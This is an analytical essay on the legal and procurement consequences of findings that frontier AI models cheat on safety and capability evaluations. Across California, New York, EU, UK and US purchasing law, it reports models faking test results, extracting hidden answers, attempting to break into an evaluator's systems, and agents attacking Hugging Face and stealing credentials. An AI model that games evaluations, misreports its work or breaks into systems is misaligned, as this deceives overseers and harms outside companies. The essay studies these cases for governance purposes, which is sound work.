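The best-known accusation under SB 53 so far concerns a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas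 Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, although it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it.

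The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with the framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was correct, not just sincere. If the "clarification" materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

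A more basic weakness of SB 53 is that developers write the rules the state enforces against them. Precise rules are easier to break than vague ones, so developers have some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The case did not involve cheating, but a cheating finding could decide a similar one. Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, and the developer relied on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer could leave out the safeguards if it counted cheating runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11 hours, but not if it dropped those runs, which gives 71 hours. Counting them as failures is METR's standard method and would be easy to defend, but a scoring choice would still have determined a legal duty. A framework that relies on such a measurement should specify in advance how to score cheating runs.

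### Penalties and enforcement

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million, and it is trivial for OpenAI. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty provision doesn't mention them.

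Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law over the company's cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

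### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026) lists the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

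The amendments brought the law close to California's. It has the same size thresholds, the same ban on misleading statements and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, including the clause on deception and its evaluation exception. (Wiley's summary leaves out the exception, but the bill contains it.) The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
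| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | how the developer "approaches" each topic | "in detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
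| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's 72-hour deadline makes an evaluator's private report more important, because the period can start once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it hasn't finished its own investigation. A developer that received transcripts showing its model tampering with internal monitoring couldn't safely delay reporting while it disputed the evaluator's conclusions. If the RAISE Act had applied to the Hugging Face attack, and the attack was reportable, OpenAI would have had until about 22 July, about 12 days less than under California law.

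The new office, which developers will fund through fees, can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could try to use these powers to make developers disclose findings that their models cheated on safety tests, but a developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act's purpose.

New York's Attorney General enforces the main duties, and the Act does not give private parties a right to sue. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from an incident. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, a developer could argue that a benchmark with impossible tasks was responsible.

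### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute (pre-emption) or a court can strike one down.

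Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills that would override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the Senate draft, a cheating finding could carry more weight than it does under either state law, because it might help show that a developer had been careless or that a model was unsafe to release.

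Neither draft has become law, and the White House Accord that six companies joined in September is voluntary. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think a federal standard could follow.

Under both state laws, if the federal government adopts a reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own, the state office can let developers comply with the federal rule instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 also doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so if Congress passed a pre-emption statute with no reporting duty, California would have no reporting duty to enforce.

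## What can authorities in the EU and the UK do with a finding?

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, test the model, require changes and impose large fines. A finding can give the Commission a reason to use these powers, but doesn't trigger them automatically. No British authority has comparable powers over AI developers, although AISI made some of the best-known findings.

### Which models do the EU rules cover?

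The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. It places extra duties on the providers (usually the developers) of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

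According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against cyberattack.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This later date applies to OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which CAISI caught cheating, but not to GPT-5.6 Sol.

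The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that exercises those powers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT is one such system.

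### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code. Its safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires each signatory to send the AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Breaking the Code isn't in itself an infringement of the Act, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way of showing compliance.

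The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek isn't on the list, and Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed by 30 July. Article 55 also binds non-signatories, which must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

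The Code requires evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning that results are as accurate as possible and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. It suggests detailed inspection of transcripts as one way to show this. A developer that reported a capability score without checking for cheating would have trouble meeting that standard.

Signatories must also try to draw out the model's full abilities and leave a safety margin for measurement errors. If the safety threshold were 50 hours, as in the earlier example, a developer that relied only on METR's 11-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not meet these requirements, because the estimate may understate what the model can do.

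The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but five samples can easily miss cheating. If a model cheats in 12.6% of runs, the share AISI's monitor flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol, five random transcripts have about a 49% chance of including a case. At CAISI's rate of 0.3% on Cybench, the chance is about 1.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

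A developer must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. METR's June evaluation is a borderline case under this definition, because OpenAI had the right to block some conclusions but didn't use it.

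After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to any chains of thought. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. A signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

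These terms are better than most METR has worked under. But they apply most clearly to evaluators with post-release access under the Code, so they might not have overridden the contract for METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

### Is cheating a "serious incident"?

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

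- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Ordinary cheating on a test leads to none of these. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The word "indirectly" gives some support to the argument that cheating counts as one, because a false safety score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But the definition requires the harm to have happened, and at the time of the test it hasn't.

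Cheating is therefore normally better read as evidence that a risk assessment may be unsound. This reading is still largely consistent with the law's preventive purpose, because the Code requires developers to update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", even if no harm has occurred. Its examples include "near misses", where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and developments that suggest the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

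Three earlier cases would come out differently:

| Event | Serious incident? | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in one of METR's tests | No | Update the Model Report if its case for accepting the risks depended on results that cheating distorted |
| A model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems | No, but probably a near miss | Update the Model Report if the attempt undermines that case |
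| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably under the Code, less clearly under the Act | Send the AI Office a first report within five days |

AISI reports that the model in the second case did no damage and leaked no information, but that its attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI doesn't name the model, so outsiders can't tell which developer should respond.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks. The Act's list doesn't mention cybersecurity, and under the Code the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. OpenAI could argue that stolen credentials and four copied code repositories are not serious harm to property. The Commission could reply that compromising a company's live systems is serious harm to property, or that the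 attack breached data protection rules if it exposed personal data.

OpenAI could also point out that most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. But the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, and the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. I think a signatory to the Code should have reported the attack, though it is uncertain whether the Act itself required a report.

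If the five days ran from 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity, the first report was due around 24 July. A later report would have to analyse the root cause, including what contributed to the model's behaviour and which safeguards failed. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded much of this from their investigation. Incident reports are confidential, so the lack of a published report doesn't mean that OpenAI didn't file one. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers less reason to avoid it.

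### How a finding could lead to an order

The AI Office accepts complaints about AI systems it supervises, and has separate channels for whistleblowers who work with developers and for companies that build products on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If METR wanted the Commission to act on its GPT-5.6 Sol finding, and its concern was the model itself and not a product such as ChatGPT, none of these channels would clearly apply. METR could still write to the AI Office, which can investigate on its own initiative.

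METR could also approach the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) adds that a simple majority of members must agree, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Transcripts of agents attacking outside companies would make a much stronger case than a high cheating rate on coding tasks, which probably wouldn't be concrete enough.

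With or without an alert, the Commission can demand information under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. It could ask OpenAI for its test results, its incident records and its copy of anything METR wrote privately. OpenAI's documentation should already contain some of this, because *Article 53* requires developers to record how they tested a model and the results. The Commission can fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

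If those answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own tests under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the AI Office to request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The AI Office can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the tests. No evaluator in the United States or Britain has a comparable legal right.

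The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, but METR might struggle to qualify because it has recently worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, during at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the organisations with the most experience of finding cheating are also the most likely to have such ties.

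*Article 93* gives the European Commission its power to require changes. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation and with representatives in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". METR's finding could lead to such an evaluation but couldn't replace it. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the article doesn't expressly require an evaluation first. These are formally requests, but refusing one can lead to a fine.

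The Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. A time-horizon estimate made unreliable by cheating would fall far short of that standard, but an ongoing attack like the one on Hugging Face might meet it.

More serious steps require stronger evidence. An alert requires a reason to suspect, while mitigation requires a substantiated concern. EU courts have no equivalent of the US hearsay rule. They assess evidence freely according to its reliability, so the Commission could put METR's report directly into its file and argue about its weight.

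### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The Commission must show that the developer infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently", which refers to the company's conduct, so nobody has to decide what the model intended. A developer doesn't break the Act just because its model cheats, but its position is much weaker if it knew that cheating had distorted a safety test and kept relying on the result. An evaluator's report helps prove that knowledge, as it would under California's ban on misleading statements. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to repeat METR's finding in its system card is some evidence of care.

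The Commission would also struggle to fine a developer for conduct that ended before 2 August 2026, because EU law restricts retroactive penalties. A failure that continued after that date, such as never filing a required report, would be easier to punish. Any fine goes to public funds, and people harmed by a product would have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the EU Product Liability Directive.

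### What rights does the developer have?

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can ask for more time, and its reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer can also object that an outside expert lacks independence or qualifications. For orders such as a recall, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* points to the general EU rules on product surveillance, which require authorities to give reasons and normally to allow at least 10 working days for a response.

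After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer can see every document mentioned in them, with confidential parts removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except the Commission's internal documents, but they may not share the contents with the developer. This would work well in a dispute about cheating, because the experts could read the transcripts and secret test tasks without giving the developer material to train on.

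Evaluators need to know this before they volunteer evidence, because anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may grant such access. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than good.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, starting with the General Court, and could also raise its technical objections to the finding there. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase one.

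### Has the Commission acted on a finding?

The Commission does not appear to have opened proceedings, ordered changes or imposed a fine under the AI Act because of a cheating finding. It may have questioned developers privately. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, but it did so under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and the investigation concerned sexually explicit images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

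The Hugging Face attack came just before the Commission's powers took effect. On 30 July, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence". The Commission could not yet fine anyone then, so the criticism would be stronger now that it can.

Staffing is one likely constraint. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The work of Wijk and colleagues showed that investigating even one incident takes substantial resources. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

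### Britain can find cheating but can't order a remedy

AISI has the technical skill that the Commission is still building. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code cited AISI's recruitment as an example for the AI Office to follow, and remarked that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce". When a model tried to break into AISI's systems, AISI could strengthen its security, publish an account and raise the matter with the developer, but it had no statutory power to demand training records, require a fix or keep the model off the market.

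The UK has no statute for frontier models comparable to the AI Act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim, but the government has not introduced a bill to carry it out. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced private member's bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI authority, but neither became law.

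Existing UK regulators could act in some cases. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for misleading consumers, which could cover a developer that advertised a score it knew to be false. The Information Commissioner could investigate if a cheating model exposed personal data. Cheating alone would not be enough for either regulator to act, and neither appears to have used these powers over a finding that a model cheated.

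An AISI finding could have more legal effect in the EU than in the UK. Signatories of the EU's Code must consider relevant risk information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, and the Code gives the international network of AI safety institutes, to which AISI belongs, as an example. If the AI Office endorsed AISI's work, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to consider its findings of cheating when identifying their models' systemic risks for the EU. No British law requires them to do the same.

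## Can a buyer reject a model because of a finding?

A public buyer can usually reject a model because of a cheating finding if its published criteria cover the problem and the finding is relevant to the work. Excluding the model's developer from public contracts is much harder, because exclusion rules mostly concern the honesty and reliability of companies. No public body appears to have rejected a bid, cancelled a contract or excluded a supplier because of a cheating finding.

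### Where a finding can enter a purchase

US agencies buy mainly under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which lets them restrict competition only as far as their needs require. A ban on every model with a published finding would be easy to challenge, because it would exclude models that METR, AISI or CAISI had tested and allow models that nobody had examined. A performance requirement is safer. The agency could require an agent to complete sample tasks without disabling tests, fetching existing answers or leaving its permitted environment.

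An agency has to score bids on the factors it announced. It could probably count a finding that a model cheated under a factor such as "technical risk", even if the solicitation (the call for bids) doesn't mention cheating. If the only factors are price and benchmark scores, the agency can't add cheating as a factor afterwards, but it can still ask whether a score is valid. Hamin and Edelman note that cheating makes a measurement less useful for decisions about real-world adoption. A buyer that awards points for a SWE-bench Verified score should therefore ask each bidder how it counted the runs in which its model cheated.

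Standard commercial terms also let an agency test what it has bought and demand a repair or replacement. The Pentagon already tests AI models before using them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses, without Anthropic's supervision. A buyer that runs its own tests can use a published finding mainly to decide what to test for.

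Memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget add duties for agencies, except for national security systems. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using any that don't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless an official grants a waiver. A tool that fixes bugs in an office calendar would probably fall outside this category.

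M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchases. It encourages agencies to test proposed systems where feasible, and to write contracts that allow continued testing and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, is mainly about ideological bias, but it also calls for language models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. An agent that fabricates test results arguably doesn't meet that standard. None of the three memoranda appears to mention cheating on evaluations.

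The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, has proposed a standard AI clause. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that this draft included requirements on performance and managing changes, and would have overridden the seller's own commercial terms.

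The revised clause that GSA published on 17 June covers contractors that process government data through large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that contractors would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, and could keep trade secrets out of the required documentation. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It is mainly about protecting data, so a buyer worried about cheating would need to add its own terms.

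### A model's behaviour and a supplier's integrity

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must decide that the bidder is "responsible". Part 9 of the FAR lists what to check, including the bidder's finances, past performance, integrity and business ethics, and operational controls such as quality assurance. (The government began rewriting the FAR in 2025, so an agency has to check which version applies to its purchase.) Evidence about cheating may belong under different headings, or outside this check altogether:

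| Evidence | What it mainly concerns | Where a buyer can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 looked up walkthroughs in CAISI's tests | the model's behaviour | requirements, scoring and acceptance tests |
| OpenAI took more than a week to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face | the company's controls | the responsibility check, and monitoring after award |
| OpenBlock hid encrypted benchmark solutions in its agent | the company's integrity | the responsibility check, and possibly exclusion |

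Agencies can often deal with a model's bad behaviour through ordinary contract management. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Cheating is harder to fix than unwanted refusals, but an agency could also start by asking for a different version or set-up.

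Debarment excludes a company from federal contracts across the executive branch, usually for no more than three years. It is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. The grounds include fraud convictions, serious breaches of public contracts, and any other cause serious enough to affect the company's present responsibility. Without a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, and the company must have a chance to respond.

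A model's unprompted cheating doesn't fit any of the specific grounds for debarment. The general ground might apply if the developer's managers knew that the model was faking results in government work and hid it. Even then, a debarred developer's product could reach the government through another company. Contractors normally can't give a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, which could include a widely sold coding agent.

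Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, makes a similar distinction. The grounds on which a public authority may exclude a supplier include professional misconduct, a serious breach of an earlier public contract, and gaining an unfair advantage by giving misleading information in a procurement. The authority must also conclude that the problem is continuing or likely to recur, and must give the supplier a chance to respond. A minister can put a supplier on a central debarment list. An AISI finding could help show that a bidder knowingly quoted a false score, but it is not itself a ground for exclusion. An authority that only wants a more reliable model can include reliability in its award criteria.

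### Bid protests

A losing bidder in the United States can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. GAO decides within 100 days, and a prompt protest normally puts the contract on hold. GAO reviews whether the buying agency followed its announced criteria and judged the bids reasonably, but it doesn't rescore them. A bidder who objects to a requirement in the solicitation has to protest before bids are due.

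A protest over a cheating finding would probably focus on whether the evaluator had tested the version on offer and whether the agency had treated all bidders alike. If an agency marked down GPT-5.6 Sol because of AISI's study and gave full marks to a Google model, its decision would be vulnerable because the study covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models. The decision would be much easier to defend if the agency had run both models on the same tasks.

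Only an actual or prospective bidder can protest. AI developers often sell to the government through resellers, and if the reseller loses, the developer normally has to rely on it to bring the case. The responsibility check likewise applies to the reseller, although the contracting officer may also look at important subcontractors.

A company has stronger rights if the agency questions its honesty. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the military refused contracts to a dairy supplier because an audit cast doubt on its integrity, and the supplier learned the reason only afterwards. A federal appeals court held that this violated due process. An agency that calls a developer dishonest because of METR's evidence should therefore show the developer that evidence first. The agency has more freedom if it only says that another model performed better.

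### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The main recent litigation over excluding an AI developer concerned restrictions on military use, not cheating. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the department declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge these decisions in different courts, which disagreed.

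The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that Anthropic should have had notice beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

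On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). This statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a bad motive isn't necessary. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

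The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have limited the statute to deceptive and intentionally subversive acts. The majority's definition of "manipulate" covers a great deal of ordinary engineering. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, points out that the majority took the word to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control".

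On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

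If the September ruling stands, an agency could try to use a cheating finding in the same way. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the same is true of any developer whose model cheats. But the statute requires a person to manipulate the product, and a developer that tried and failed to train cheating out of a model hasn't obviously done that. Under Henderson's reading, the agency's argument would fail completely. The argument would be stronger against a company like OpenBlock, whose staff built the deception into the product.

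The two courts also differed on notice. The D.C. Circuit accepted notice after the exclusion because the department needed to act quickly. The same court had ruled in August, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence before labeling a company a security risk, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. A cheating rate published months earlier would rarely create such a need, but an attack in progress, like the one on Hugging Face, could.

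At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the Pentagon would worry about Claude's unpredictability even without its other complaints, while the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A cheating finding is good evidence of unpredictability, but it does little to show that a company can't be trusted. Anthropic's lawyer argued that if a model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can decline to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On that view, an agency that is concerned about a finding hardly ever needs an exclusion order.

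### An example: buying a coding agent

Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its internal software, and the cheapest bid uses GPT-5.6 Sol. The agency reads that the model tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's runs on hacking tests.

The agency can infer that the model sometimes breaks rules to finish a task, so someone should check its work. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, which suggests keeping the model away from code without good tests. The agency can't infer that one in eight bug fixes will be false, because that rate includes failed attempts and comes from hacking tests run under other conditions.

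The agency should therefore run its own test. It could ask each bidder's agent to fix 150 old bugs, with the known fixes removed from everything the agent can reach and the same rules, tools and safeguards it would have in normal use. The agency should add a few impossible tasks and tell the agents to report any task that can't be done. Reviewers would look for disabled tests, code written only to pass the visible tests, and false claims of success.

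If the 12.6% rate carried over, 25 independent tasks would reveal at least one case of cheating about 97% of the time. Showing that a model rarely cheats takes more tasks. If 150 tasks produced no cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the cheating rate would be about 2%.

The agency can then turn the results into a cost. Suppose the agent will do 2,000 tasks a month and fakes 1% of them, and human review catches 80% of the fakes. Four false fixes get through each month. If each costs $5,000 to find and repair, the agency should add $20,000 a month to that bid when it compares prices. For a rival that faked 0.1%, it would add only $2,000. This method treats cheating like any other defect, and lets a cheap model win if its faults are cheap to correct. It suits routine bug fixes better than tasks in which a single fake could be disastrous. The agency would have to announce the method in the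 solicitation.

Four contract clauses would help after the award:

| Clause | What it could require | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of adverse findings | The supplier reports any finding that the model cheated, public or private, within ten days | The developer may hold an evaluator's private report that the evaluator can't publish |
| Access to logs | The agency keeps full records of the agent's actions where the agent can't alter them, and may show them to outside experts | The model's own account of its work is unreliable |
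| Retest after updates | The supplier may not change the model, harness or safeguards until the new version passes the agency's tests | One product name can cover several versions |
| Termination | The contract defines cheating, sets the level that counts as a breach, and gives the supplier one chance to pass a retest | The parties won't have to argue later about whether a finding proves a breach |

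A supplier that is a reseller needs matching promises from the developer. Otherwise, it may have nothing to report and no logs to hand over. The agency can usually manage without the raw chain of thought, which developers will probably resist sharing.

Federal agencies can normally end a contract "for convenience" without proving a breach, but they have to pay for the work done and some of the supplier's costs. A termination clause therefore mostly affects who pays, though it also affects the supplier's reputation, since a termination for cause counts against the supplier in later bids.

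### Warranties and false claims

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard terms for commercial products, the seller warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. Frequently faking bug fixes might breach that warranty, but an occasional fake probably wouldn't, because buyers expect some errors from software. A buyer could more easily enforce a specific promise, such as one that the benchmark scores in the bid exclude every run in which the developer knows the model cheated.

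Under the same terms, the agency must act on a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. A supplier could argue that a widely reported finding started that period, even if nobody at the agency had read it.

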